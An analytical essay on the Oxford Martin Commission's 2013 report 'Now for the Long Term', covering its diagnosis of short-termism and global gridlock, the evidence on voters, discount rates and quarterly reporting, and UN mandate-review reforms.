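# "Now for the Long Term": the Oxford Martin Commission's diagnosis of short-termism and global gridlock

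## The Commission's report and the argument it makes

*Now for the Long Term* is a report on why governments, companies and international bodies fail to act on long-term problems they already know about. The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, a panel of 19 public figures, published it in October 2013. The Commission mainly blamed short-termism and gridlock. Short-termism means giving near-term results more weight than the decision-maker's own aims, or the interests of the people affected, would justify. Gridlock is a lasting failure of states to agree or act on shared problems even though they would gain from cooperating.

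### Origin and membership

The Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research institute at the University of Oxford, convened the Commission. James Martin, who wrote or co-wrote more than a hundred books, including *The Wired Society*, founded the school in 2005 and died in 2013, the year the report came out. He believed that humanity stood at a crossroads and that this century could be its best or its worst, and the Commission opened its argument with this idea.

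The Commission first met in Oxford on 3 September 2012. The Oxford Martin School described its task in *World leaders to tackle short-termism in global decision-making* (2012) as finding ways past the impasse in economic, climate, trade and security negotiations, and keeping short-term crisis management from overwhelming strategy. Pascal Lamy, then Director-General of the World Trade Organization, was chair, and Ian Goldin, the school's director and a professor of globalisation and development, was vice-chair.

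Many of the Commission members listed in the University of Oxford's *Combating 'short-termism' in modern politics* had run large institutions. Michelle Bachelet had been President of Chile, Jean-Claude Trichet had headed the European Central Bank, and Trevor Manuel and Liu He held senior planning posts in South Africa and China. Amartya Sen, Nicholas Stern and Martin Rees came from universities, and Mo Ibrahim, Nandan Nilekani and Arianna Huffington from business and the media. Several members had therefore led the kind of organisation whose failures they were now explaining, which gave them inside knowledge but narrowed the range of voices. Angus Hanton, who attended the launch for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity concerned with fairness between generations, pointed out that a commission for future generations had no young members.

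The Oxford Martin School launched *Now for the Long Term* in London on 16 October 2013. The world was still recovering from the financial crisis, and the US government had shut down because Congress could not agree on a budget. In a launch-day article, Lamy and Goldin called the shutdown an extreme example of gridlock. The school counted more than 800,000 downloads of the report in the first four months, according to its brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*.

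### The argument

The report has three parts. Part A, "Possible Futures", describes the major trends of the century, the challenges they create and what experts already know about responding to them. Part B, "Responsible Futures", covers past successes and failures of cooperation, then what makes change hard. Part C, "Practical Futures", contains the recommendations. Michael Marien, in *Book Reviews*, thought these titles described the contents poorly. He considered Part B excellent but suggested calling it "Previous Successes and Barriers to Change".

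The Commission does not lay out its case as a formal argument. Reconstructed as a series of premises, it runs like this:

1. Megatrends are making the world's problems larger and more connected.
2. Much of what should be done about these problems is already known.
3. Action lags all the same, because five "shaping factors" (institutions, time, political engagement and public trust, growing complexity, and cultural biases) make change hard.
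4. Past successes show that people can overcome obstacles of this kind.

The conclusion is that governments, companies and international bodies should change the incentives and institutions that hold action back.

The Commission saw many of the new risks as consequences of success rather than decline, since the same growth and integration that raised living standards also used up natural resources and tied distant economies together. Lamy and Goldin wrote that the average person was about eight times richer than a century earlier, and that nearly a billion people had left extreme poverty in two decades.

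The argument depends mostly on the claim that the remedies are largely known. If that is true, more research will not close the gap between knowledge and action, and the explanation must lie in politics and institutions. Lamy said at the launch, in remarks that the Oxford Martin School published, "What's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action." The handful of past successes the report cites can show that long-term cooperation is possible, but whether today's problems resemble the ones that states solved depends on the cases.

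### The seven megatrends

A megatrend is a large, slow change, such as ageing or urbanisation, that affects many countries and policy fields at once. The European Commission's *What is the Megatrends Hub* adds that the change must already be observable and must be likely to keep its influence for a few decades. According to Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*, a forecast gives a future value for some quantity, usually from a model or from extending a past trend, and often with a band of uncertainty. A scenario is one of several plausible stories about the future, and nobody has to believe that any of them will come true. So population ageing is a megatrend, "9.6 billion people in 2050" is a forecast, and a world that splits into rich and poor blocs is a scenario.

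The distinction affects how far anyone can test the Commission's starting point. A forecast can be wrong even if the megatrend behind it continues, and a megatrend without a date or a number is very hard to refute. The European Environment Agency published factsheets on 15 such studies in *Global megatrends assessment* (2015). It noted that the Commission set no specific time frame, used "drivers" and "megatrends" interchangeably and gave little information about its method.

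The Commission grouped its megatrends under seven headings:

- **Demographics:** continued population growth, and ageing.
- **Mobility:** migration, the growth of cities and the rise of a larger middle class that will consume more.
- **Society:** rising inequality and unemployment, even as poverty rates fall.
- **Geopolitics:** the shift of power towards developing countries, in a world where merchandise trade had reached $18.2 trillion in 2011.
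- **Sustainability:** pressure on water, food and energy, made worse by climate change, with two in every three countries expected to be short of water by 2025.
- **Health:** the growing burden of non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and cancer, alongside new infections in a world where up to 2 billion people may live in slums by 2030.
- **Technology:** the spread of fast communications, and the difficulty of leaving carbon-based energy and transport systems once economies depend on them.

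Such a trend becomes a problem of governance when the people who could act on its cause are not the people who suffer its effects. Air pollution is a clear example. European emissions of the gases that form ground-level ozone have fallen considerably in recent decades, but ozone levels have not fallen at most monitoring stations. The European Environment Agency attributes this partly to gases that drift in from other parts of the world. A European government can regulate its own factories and cars, but reducing pollution from abroad requires the agreement of states that would bear the cost and have their own priorities. The growth of slums can create the same problem. Sanitation is a city's responsibility, but an infection that spreads in a crowded district can travel along trade and transport routes, leaving other countries dependent on a health service they neither pay for nor control.

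With ageing the separation is in time. Pension and care costs build up over decades, while the unpopularity of a reform arrives at once.

### Comparison with "Global Trends 2030"

Much of this list was familiar in 2013. Ten months earlier, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for American policymakers, had published *Global Trends 2030* (2012). Its introduction defines megatrends as factors likely to occur under any scenario, and "game-changers" as variables whose course is far less certain. The report has four megatrends, six game-changers and four scenarios (Ensia, 2013). The Commission's headings fit into that scheme roughly as follows.

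| The Commission's heading | Nearest match in "Global Trends 2030" |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Megatrend: demographic patterns |
| Mobility | Urbanisation and a growing middle class, as parts of the megatrends |
| Society | Scenario: "Gini-out-of-the-Bottle", a world of greater inequality |
| Geopolitics | Megatrend: diffusion of power |
| Sustainability | Megatrend: food, water and energy |
| Health | No heading of its own |
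| Technology | Game-changer: the impact of new technologies |

Reviewers noticed the overlap. *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013), a review for the Council on Foreign Relations, described the megatrends as familiar and found the newer thinking in the account of why governance fails. Marien also judged the two lists largely similar, and saw the main difference in their purpose, since the intelligence analysts described possible worlds while the Commission recommended what to do. The Oxford Martin School's website carried "Global Trends 2030" as a "Commission Resource", so the two lists are probably not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

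The intelligence analysts treated greater inequality as one possible future, while the Commission treated it as a trend already under way, and Marien thought the Commission was right. The analysts also listed a "governance gap" among the game-changers, as something that might or might not widen. The Commission believed the gap already existed and wrote its report to explain it.

### Two trends against newer figures

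Population is the easier of the two to check. When the Commission was writing, the United Nations' central projection was 9.6 billion people in 2050, with growth continuing to the end of the century. Revisions at the time tended to be upward, and Marien expected projections for 2050 to reach 10 billion within a few years. But the United Nations (2024) now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it projected for that year a decade earlier. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years before. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

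The long-range population forecast was too high, but the demographic megatrend continues in a different form. Lower birth rates mean fewer people to feed and house late in the century, but also older societies. Of the two trends under the Commission's demographic heading, growth is therefore less alarming and ageing more so.

The Commission used the volume of trade as a sign of how closely countries had become tied together, but the more recent evidence on trade is harder to interpret. Government policy has since turned against openness. Oxford Economics, citing the monitoring project Global Trade Alert, reports that governments introduced almost three times as many new harmful trade measures in 2024 as in 2015. This does not show that trade fell. The UK government's *Global Trade Outlook* (2025) still treats people, technology and global connectivity as the fundamental influences on the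 long-term outlook, and shocks as shorter-lived ones. Countries may continue to depend on one another while their governments grow less willing to cooperate, which would worsen the problem the Commission described. Goldin warned in 2012 that neglect of systemic risk and inequality would lead to protectionism and nationalism. The newer figures are consistent with his warning, but they cannot show that he was right about the cause.

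### What holds action back, and what the Commission proposed

Large, connected problems do not by themselves explain inaction. For that the Commission turned to its five shaping factors:

- **Institutions:** many organisations have struggled to adapt to a closely connected world, and they lack legitimacy, authority and effectiveness as a result.
- **Time:** political and business cycles direct attention to near-term results, with some notable exceptions.
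- **Political engagement and public trust:** politics has not adapted to new methods and new participants, and young people in particular are losing interest in parties and confidence in leaders.
- **Growing complexity:** problems can escalate much faster than anyone can solve them.
- **Cultural biases:** globalisation can amplify cultural differences and shut out important voices, so that countries lack common values on which to base joint action.

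The recommendations fall into five groups: coalitions of countries, companies and cities; more open institutions that face regular review; changes to accounting, subsidies and discounting so that future people count for more; investment in the young; and a shared set of global values.

Several of the proposals would mainly supply information. Worldstat would check the quality of global statistics, CyberEx would give early warning of threats to computer networks, and a new index would track how well countries and companies serve the long term. These proposals are somewhat at odds with Lamy's remark that knowledge is not what is missing. The Council on Foreign Relations reviewer read the report as resting on the belief that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to agreement, and objected that states often understand a problem but disagree about who should pay.

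Lamy's account of the process partly resolves the contradiction. He told The Conversation about building a chain from knowledge to awareness, then to political energy, and then to action. Better statistics could help where experts know what to do but voters and ministers do not. They would help much less with a minister who understands the problem but expects to lose votes by dealing with it. The same reviewer found no thorough discussion in the report of how to change such a minister's incentives.

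## Short-termism in politics and business

A minister who delays a flood barrier to pay for hospital beds may be neglecting the future or may be setting sensible priorities. Judging the decision against the minister's own aims and the interests of the people affected helps to tell which. The political philosopher Simon Caney, whose research the Oxford Martin School helped to fund, builds a similar distinction into his concept of harmful short-termism in *Political Institutions for the Future*.

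In Caney's first kind of short-termism, people leave themselves worse off, as when a country commits to an energy system that will foreseeably cost it more than an alternative would. In the second kind, one generation breaks its obligations to later ones, and may well gain by doing so. How common the second kind is depends on what generations owe each other. Someone who thinks each generation need only leave its successors enough for a decent life will find less of it than someone who wants roughly equal opportunities across time.

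Three other things look like short-termism but are not necessarily. One is putting urgent needs first. A government that pays for famine relief before a sea wall is not short-termist if delaying the relief would do more harm than delaying the wall.

Caution under uncertainty can also lead to short-termism. Waiting is reasonable when better information will arrive soon and delay does little harm, but it becomes short-termism when the delay itself removes options. Caney cites David Collingridge's observation that nobody can foresee the need to change a new technology while change is still easy, and that change has become slow and expensive by the time the need is obvious. The Commission thought governments misused uncertainty. According to Marien, in *Sixteen Worldviews*, it contrasted people's readiness to insure against personal risks with the use of uncertainty about climate change as an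 excuse for doing nothing.

The third is discounting, which needs some arithmetic.

### What a discount rate contains

Discounting expresses future costs and benefits in today's money. Economists value a sum due in *t* years by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. Damage of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £249,000 today at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and about £7,600 at 5 per cent. Spending £100,000 now to prevent that damage is therefore worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

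The 1.4 per cent comes from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government, published some years before he joined the Commission. In the summary by Daunton (2021), the low rate leads to the conclusion that action must be immediate and drastic, at a cost of about 1 per cent of total production. The UK government uses 3.5 per cent for projects of up to 30 years, and a declining rate after that. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the formula behind it:

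*r* = δ + *L* + μ*g*

The last term reflects growth. Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they become richer. If people a century from now are several times richer, losing a pound will hurt them less than it would hurt people today. *L* allows for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the project's benefits. The remaining term, δ, is the pure rate of time preference, which counts people's welfare for less only because they live later.

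Economists disagree about the right value of pure time preference, and CCCEP's *Researchers find new way of valuing the welfare of future generations* attributes the disagreement to different ethical views. Some argue for 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, the welfare of someone living 45 years from now counts for about 96 per cent as much as that of someone today. At 1.5 per cent, it counts for about half as much.

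Stern's 0.1 per cent was an allowance for the risk of extinction, so it works like *L* in the formula. The other 1.3 percentage points came from growth. Growth alone would reduce the £1 million to about £275,000, and the extinction allowance reduces it further to £249,000. If Stern had replaced that allowance with a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent, the figure would have fallen to about £63,000, with the same expected damage and growth.

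The Commission objected to this kind of reduction. In its executive summary, which ICMICA-MIIC has reposted in full, it rejects discounting against future generations "simply because they are born tomorrow and not today". Marien records that the full report also called for lower discount rates in general, and for more attention to ethics, risk and the scale of possible damage. The general call for lower rates needs a separate argument, because a rate of 5 per cent may contain no pure time preference, for instance if consumption grows by 2.5 per cent a year and μ is 2. A critic of that rate would have to dispute the growth forecast, perhaps because climate damage will slow growth, or the value of μ.

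Some economists also reject the Commission's ethical starting point. *Government discount controversies* (2015) concludes that the arguments for a zero or near-zero rate of pure time preference (δ) do not hold up well under scrutiny. A high discount rate therefore does not prove short-termism.

### How short cycles shorten decisions

According to the Council on Foreign Relations review, the Commission blamed electoral, media, budgetary and business cycles for short-termism. In each cycle, people face rewards or penalties before the long-term results of their decisions are visible.

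A politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason to put off an unpopular pension reform, because a later government will get the credit for it. The successor then faces the same choice. Caney adds that shorter terms of office reduce how far ahead a politician can plan. He cites a British parliamentary committee that in 2007 gave pension reform as an example of this kind of delay.

Round-the-clock news coverage puts pressure on politicians to show at once that they are doing something, which favours quick announcements over ten-year programmes.

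Officials who face a review every year or every three years concentrate on what the review measures. Preventive spending is a cost in this year's accounts, but the saving appears in a later budget, perhaps another department's.

In the United States, listed companies announce earnings every quarter, and investors compare the results with a target. If executives' pay depends on the share price, they can gain by cutting research or maintenance to reach the target. *Sustainable growth requires long-term focus*, a VoxEU article presenting the Commission's case, reports that the average holding period for shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell from six years in 1975 to nearly six months in 2010. But high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds, pull this average down even if pension funds keep their shares as long as before. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of faster trading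 than of how far ahead the typical owner looks.

The Commission treated political engagement and public trust as a separate shaping factor, but young people's loss of interest and confidence in politics also affects time horizons. The Commission thought that changes in the media and a decline in independent journalism had made this loss worse. Young people will live longest with the results of today's decisions, so politicians have less reason to care about those results if the young do not vote. Distrust also matters because long-term policies require voters to give something up now for a promised benefit later, and people who do not believe politicians' promises have good reason to refuse.

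Research on British adolescents supports only part of this description. Royal Holloway's *Willing but wary* found "conditional engagement" rather than apathy: young people were open to taking part, but many doubted that politicians would listen to them or improve their future. Those more anxious about the future trusted parties less and were less likely to say they would vote. Distrust therefore seems a better description than loss of interest, at least in Britain.

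The Commission acknowledged exceptions, and Finland is the best known. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, as the Finnish MP Tynkkynen recalled in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism* (2014). The government must publish a report about the future on a subject the prime minister chooses. The committee helps the opposition prepare a response and does its own research on long-term trends. This puts distant problems on the parliamentary agenda but does not oblige anyone to solve them. Caney wants a stronger version in which every policy would pass through the committee. Finland still struggles with short-term pressures and gaps in foresight skills, according to Demos Helsinki's *Towards long-term governance*.

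### Do voters punish foresight?

The electoral argument depends on voters rewarding quick benefits and ignoring investment in the future. Natural disasters are a good test of this, because governments can spend money before or after a disaster, and where disasters happen is largely random.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with votes in US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so the results depend on how spending and votes changed within each county.

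Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, and doubling it raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. The government's spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to about one cent, or five cents if firefighting grants, most of them related to terrorism, are included.

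This is strong evidence that presidents had little electoral reason to prepare for disasters, but weaker evidence that voters cared too little about the future, because about half of the estimated benefit, more than $7 per dollar, came within a single election cycle. Healy and Malhotra offered several explanations besides shortsightedness. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular household, while a flood barrier protects everyone. Relief also makes the news, and its recipients know whom to thank, but nobody can see the damage that a barrier prevented.

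In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 American adults in 2021, and another 2,104 in 2023, what they wanted from disaster policy. In the first survey, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent said the reverse. Prevention kept most of its lead after people had read arguments for both sides. Most people with low trust in government also put prevention first, which counts against the idea that distrust makes voters refuse to pay for the future.

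Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they support prevention, and these samples were not random. But the authors also checked real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they passed as often as other measures. The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely find out which politicians have funded it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. On this reading, the electoral pressure is real, but part of it arises because voters and politicians are poorly informed about each other.

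Pensions are a harder test, because the costs are large and voters notice them. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States to explain why some governments imposed costs early to secure later benefits. He identified three conditions: leaders must be electorally safe enough to survive the unpopularity, expect the investment to benefit society in the long run, and have the institutional capacity to carry it out against the organised groups that would have to pay. Canada met these conditions in the 1990s, when its governments raised pension contributions to build a reserve before the baby boomers retired.

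In Jacobs's cases, elections are an obstacle that some governments overcome. Masakazu Ogami's 2024 review of empirical and experimental studies also treats political short-termism as conditional. Hanton heard Lamy say something similar at the launch, that democracy had been too short-term in its results but did not need to be. The Commission's shaping factor is therefore too blunt an explanation. Every democracy has an electoral cycle, so the cycle alone cannot explain why Canada acted early on pensions and other countries did not.

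The problem has persisted since 2013. In a report for International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues describe a short-term bias in many political systems. They consider remedies similar to those the Commission explored: constitutional provisions for future generations, parliamentary reforms and independent oversight bodies.

### Do quarterly reports make companies invest less?

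The best-known evidence of short-termism in companies is a survey of 401 US financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in 2005. About 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. The choices were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate behaviour that reflects badly on them.

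A later McKinsey survey, published by FCLTGlobal (2014), a group that promotes long-term investment, points to causes other than impatient shareholders. Among respondents who said short-term pressure had increased, 57 per cent gave economic uncertainty as the main reason, and fewer blamed investors. At public companies, 46 per cent blamed higher earnings expectations from their own executive team. Chief executives were more likely to report an increase if their companies had done no better than competitors (74 per cent) than if they had done better (58 per cent).

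To find out whether reporting rules change what companies do, Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied US companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. Investment fell substantially at companies that had to report more often, compared with those whose reporting had not changed, and the researchers concluded that managers had become more short-sighted.

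Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Rajgopal studied the United Kingdom, which required quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. They found that introducing the rule had no significant effect on investment. Removing it also changed little at first, since fewer than one company in ten had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015.

The two results may differ because the rule changes were different. Many of the American companies had previously reported only once a year and now had to publish earnings figures more often. British companies already reported twice a year, and their extra statements could be short descriptions without full accounts. By 2007 analysts and share-based pay were also putting pressure on managers, whatever the law required. The American study is good evidence that frequent reporting can reduce investment, but the British study suggests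 that abolishing the rule will not restore that investment once investors expect quarterly figures.

This matters in the United States, where President Trump called in September 2025 for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said his agency would propose a rule change. The Oxford Martin Commission's proposals were broader. In the Oxford Martin School's *Report calls on business to take responsibility and think long-term*, Goldin called for less weight on quarterly earnings, pay tied to long-term performance, voting structures that reward long-term growth, and a "health assessment" of listed companies that would include turnover in their investments and the time they spend on strategy. Given the British experience, the proposals on pay look more promising than changing how often companies report.

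### Patrick's objection

In his Council on Foreign Relations review, Stewart Patrick complained about incentives because the Commission's agenda would require elected leaders to put long-term global interests ahead of their constituents' immediate interests. He asked how anyone would persuade the Indian parliament to abolish agricultural subsidies on which peasant communities depend.

The Commission's best answer is its proposal that governments remove harmful subsidies on fossil fuels and agriculture and redirect the money to the poor. In the Indian case, a poor farming household would lose the subsidy but receive support instead, so an MP could vote for the reform without asking those constituents to make a sacrifice for the future. Farmers who gain more from the subsidy than they would from the new support would still resist, and the rest would have to believe that the payments will continue.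 Even so, the proposal would change the MP's incentives rather than rely on statesmanship.

The proposed Long-Term Impact Index could also help. Its few indicators would include median household income, biodiversity protection and carbon neutrality. Caney, who cites the Commission's report in support of long-term performance indicators, argues that public scrutiny can harness politicians' self-interest, because they do not want to look unprepared. If Gilens and colleagues are right that voters already value prevention, an index could give politicians credit they do not get now. It would help much less with a policy like pension reform, where voters already see the cost and dislike it.

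The third answer, which Lamy and Goldin called for, is to move some decisions from day-to-day politics to independent but accountable institutions. It is the weakest of the three because politicians have to create these institutions and can usually abolish them. Israel set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and abolished it in 2006. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which scrutinised government departments' environmental records, lasted from 2000 to 2011.

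## Gridlock between states: outdated and fragmented institutions

Gridlock can arise even among governments that plan decades ahead. Short-termism, unlike gridlock, can occur within a single government. American administrations, for example, could have spent more on disaster preparedness without any other state's agreement. But suppose twenty governments would each gain from a treaty to cut emissions, even after paying their share of the cost. Each would gain more if the others paid a larger share, so they may argue over the shares for years while emissions rise. Planning further ahead can even prolong the argument. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more they stand to gain by holding out for better terms.

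The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations named short-termism and gridlock as separate problems, and solving one may do nothing to solve the other. For example, longer parliamentary terms would not settle who should pay for cutting emissions. The Commission's leaders, Lamy and Goldin, also used "gridlock" loosely. They called the US government shutdown an extreme example, though it was a dispute within one country. Two books from 2013, one of them by Goldin, deal with deadlock between countries.

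### "Divided Nations"

Oxford University Press published Goldin's *Divided Nations* on 14 March 2013, about halfway through the Commission's work. Goldin had been a vice-president of the World Bank and had worked at the OECD. According to the Oxford Martin School, he argued that the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which governments had created more than 60 years earlier for a very different world, could not manage modern risks. He focused on finance, pandemics, cyber security, migration and climate change.

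In each of them, close connections between countries spread problems across borders. Cybercriminals, for example, can work from whichever country has the weakest rules, so strict laws elsewhere give limited protection, as Lesage (2013) noted in a review of *Divided Nations*. Technology also allows individuals to do harm that once required an army, for instance with a computer virus or a pathogen. Lawson, in another review of the book, described solutions to these problems as public goods. Every country benefits from them whether or not it has paid, so each has a reason to let others pay.

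Part of Goldin's complaint was about membership. In an extract from the book, The Globalist's *Do We Need New Global Institutions?* (2013), he observed that China belonged to neither the G8, the International Energy Agency nor the International Organization for Migration. (It joined the migration body in 2016.) The G20 was more representative than the G7 but had too little authority for what people expected of it. With Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Goldin proposed five principles for deciding when and how states should act together:

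- Subsidiarity: leave a problem to national, regional or private action unless a failure to act collectively would have dramatic and irreversible consequences.
- Selective inclusion: involve the countries with the most power to solve the problem and those it affects most. For climate change, that means the twenty countries responsible for over 80 per cent of emissions, and also countries such as Bangladesh.
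- Variable geometry: at each stage, bring in only the minimum number of countries that the stage requires.
- Legitimacy: make rules that most countries understand and accept. The test is whether a government that loses under a rule goes on accepting the rules as a whole.
- Enforceability: hold governments to their promises, mainly through mutual review and public pressure, which both depend on transparency.

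Selective inclusion and variable geometry are hard to apply together. Goldin would leave Tuvalu out of talks on cutting emissions but include it in talks on coping with irreversible changes. But how fast emissions fall affects how much of Tuvalu stays above water, so a country this badly affected seems to belong in both.

Goldin wanted radical reform of existing institutions, including closing some, rather than the creation of new ones. He feared that reform would come only after a devastating crisis, as it usually had.

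### "Gridlock"

*Gridlock* (2013), by Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young, offers a historical explanation of why members fail to update ageing institutions. Hale and Held later summarised it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Beyond gridlock in world politics*. The institutions of the 1940s worked well enough for trade and investment to grow. As more countries joined the world economy and companies spread across borders, countries became more interdependent and needed to cooperate further. For some decades the institutions met that need, but their success also set off four trends that made cooperation harder.

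One cause of gridlock is multipolarity. Growth in countries such as India, China and Brazil lifted millions of people out of poverty and also increased the number of governments that must agree to a global deal. The problems also became harder because they reached further into domestic policy. Unlike a tariff cut, which takes effect at the border, a climate agreement may change how people heat their homes.

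Institutional inertia makes both trends worse. Held (2017), in *The world is in economic, political and environmental gridlock*, gives the UN Security Council as an example of a body whose established members cling to outdated rules. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members, so each can block a reform that would reduce its influence. States that cannot change an old body often create another beside it, which leads to fragmentation. Held's example is global health, where organisations such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria have multiplied, with overlapping and sometimes contradictory mandates.

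### How the two books compare with the Commission's diagnosis

Two of the Commission's five shaping factors, institutions and growing complexity, cover similar ground to the books. A third, cultural biases, does not.

| The Commission's factor | "Divided Nations" | "Gridlock" |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Bodies from the 1940s with outdated membership and too many tasks | Inertia, fragmentation and multipolarity |
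| Growing complexity | Risks that spread through close connections | Harder problems that reach into domestic policy |
| Cultural biases | No close match | No close match, though more powers bring more diverse interests |

The Commission's idea of complexity matches Hale, Held and Young's less closely than it seems to. In Marien's digest, the Commission's version is largely about speed and understanding: change is accelerating, human activity is pushing the Earth towards tipping points, and people show "remarkably limited comprehension" of how large and connected the problems are. Hale, Held and Young describe problems that states would struggle to agree on even if everyone understood them, so better information would help much less with these than with the complexity the Commission describes.

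Cultural biases are the Commission's own addition. It blamed both the lack of common values and countries' inability to speak openly to one another, but conceded that culture does not explain everything.

Goldin's influence on the Commission is easy to document, since he was its vice-chair and published *Divided Nations* while it was sitting. The book's agreement with *Now for the Long Term* therefore adds little support to either. *Gridlock* only parallels the Commission's work, though closely in places. *Addressing the Global Governance Deficit*, a HuffPost essay in the Commission's name, describes a paradox in which Western-led globalisation created a need for global structures but also helped new powers to rise, which upset the balance on which the old structures rested. Hale, Held and Young give nearly the same account in *Gridlock*. But many people were writing about rising powers and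 ageing institutions in 2013, and these writers also worked close together. Hale went on to teach at the school where Woods was dean.

### Sunset clauses as a test of inertia

To counter inertia, the Commission proposed sunset clauses, which end an organisation or programme on a set date unless its members renew it. Normally an international body continues until its members agree to close it, and those who benefit from it can resist closure. Under a sunset clause, supporters have to win the argument for keeping it.

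According to the HuffPost essay, the number of international institutions had grown steadily since the 1940s, their mandates overlapped, and governments had not closed a single agency. The essay argued that institutions that had finished their work or could not adapt should close, freeing their money for better uses. The claim about closures is slightly too strong, because the International Refugee Organization, a UN agency, closed in 1952. But UN figures suggest that the Commission was right that people rarely ask whether a task should continue.

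Those figures come from UN80, a reform programme that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, began in the organisation's 80th year. It includes a review of mandates, the decisions by which member states assign tasks to UN bodies. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025), which draws on the same review, reports that about 86 per cent of active mandates have no sunset clause or termination review. Over 30 per cent of the topics on the General Assembly's agenda in 1990 were still there in 2024. A 2006 attempt to examine mandates one by one collapsed.

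The 86 per cent figure is good evidence that review is rare. The agenda figure is weaker evidence of inertia, since a topic may stay on the agenda for decades because the problem persists.

On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on mandates by 168 votes to four (Hossain 2026, *UN80*). Its text, posted by Dodds (2026) in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*, falls well short of the Commission's proposal. States agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and to consider a review every three to five years. They promised retirement clauses only "as appropriate", though these are closer to what the Commission wanted. Existing mandates without an expiry date remain valid until the UN has fully carried them out or states decide otherwise, so continuation is still the default. The Commission also wanted institutions themselves reviewed,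 but states exempted mandates that create institutions from the review of existing mandates, unless they later agree to include them.

The resolution gives the Secretary-General until the end of December 2026 to identify inactive, duplicate or completed mandates, and a working group of member states has until 30 April 2027 to finish its task, according to IISD's *UNGA strengthens mandate creation, implementation and review* (2026).

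Sunset clauses may not be a good remedy, because states that cannot agree to reform a body may be equally unable to agree to renew it, in which case the clause would end it. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* reports that a veto ended the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years. The Security Council must periodically renew peacekeeping missions, so a single permanent member can close one that most states want to keep. In a joint submission published by the human rights group ISHR (2026), non-governmental organisations argued that standardised sunset provisions should not determine how long human rights mandates last, and that the needs of victims should come first.

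Expiry dates may also fail to address the cause of fragmentation. The blogger casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, denies that mandates cause the UN to duplicate its work. Funding is a plausible alternative cause. Donors earmark 85 per cent of their voluntary contributions to the UN, and three-quarters of government grant transactions are for less than $1 million, according to the Global Observatory article. A donor who wants a separate project can fund it whether or not another body's mandate has expired.

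### Competing interests, sovereignty and values

In his Council on Foreign Relations review, Stewart Patrick argued that the Commission had misjudged why states fail to agree. He said it blamed a lack of knowledge, but Lamy had said that action was missing, and Lamy and Goldin's launch article described a widening gap between knowledge and action. Patrick's complaint about competing national interests is stronger, because a new permanent seat on the Security Council would reduce the influence of the countries that already have one, however much knowledge states shared.

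The Commission did discuss interests. Marien's digest lists "resistance of vested interests" among the Commission's explanations for past failures, but the examples are tobacco, coal and oil companies, not states. The HuffPost essay comes closer to answering Patrick. It attributes ten years of stalled talks on trade and carbon emissions to the failure to settle whether emerging countries are rich countries with many poor people or poor countries with many rich people. The Commission's circle evidently understood the dispute, but the Commission's proposals offer no rule for dividing the costs.

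Goldin's reviewers pressed him on the same point. Lesage asked whether transfers of money and technology to developing countries were large enough, and why these countries should slow their growth when the old industrial countries had caused most of the problem. Lawson went further, writing that states ignored the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because doing so served their strategic interests, and that in this sense global governance was working very effectively. His objection challenges the idea of gridlock, which assumes that the states involved would gain from cooperating. If a state does better without an agreement, its refusal is an ordinary conflict of interest, and the others will have to pay or pressure it to join. Lawson also warned against treating connection as interdependence. Two countries may be closely connected even though one could cut the link with little harm to itself,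 and that country has less reason to compromise.

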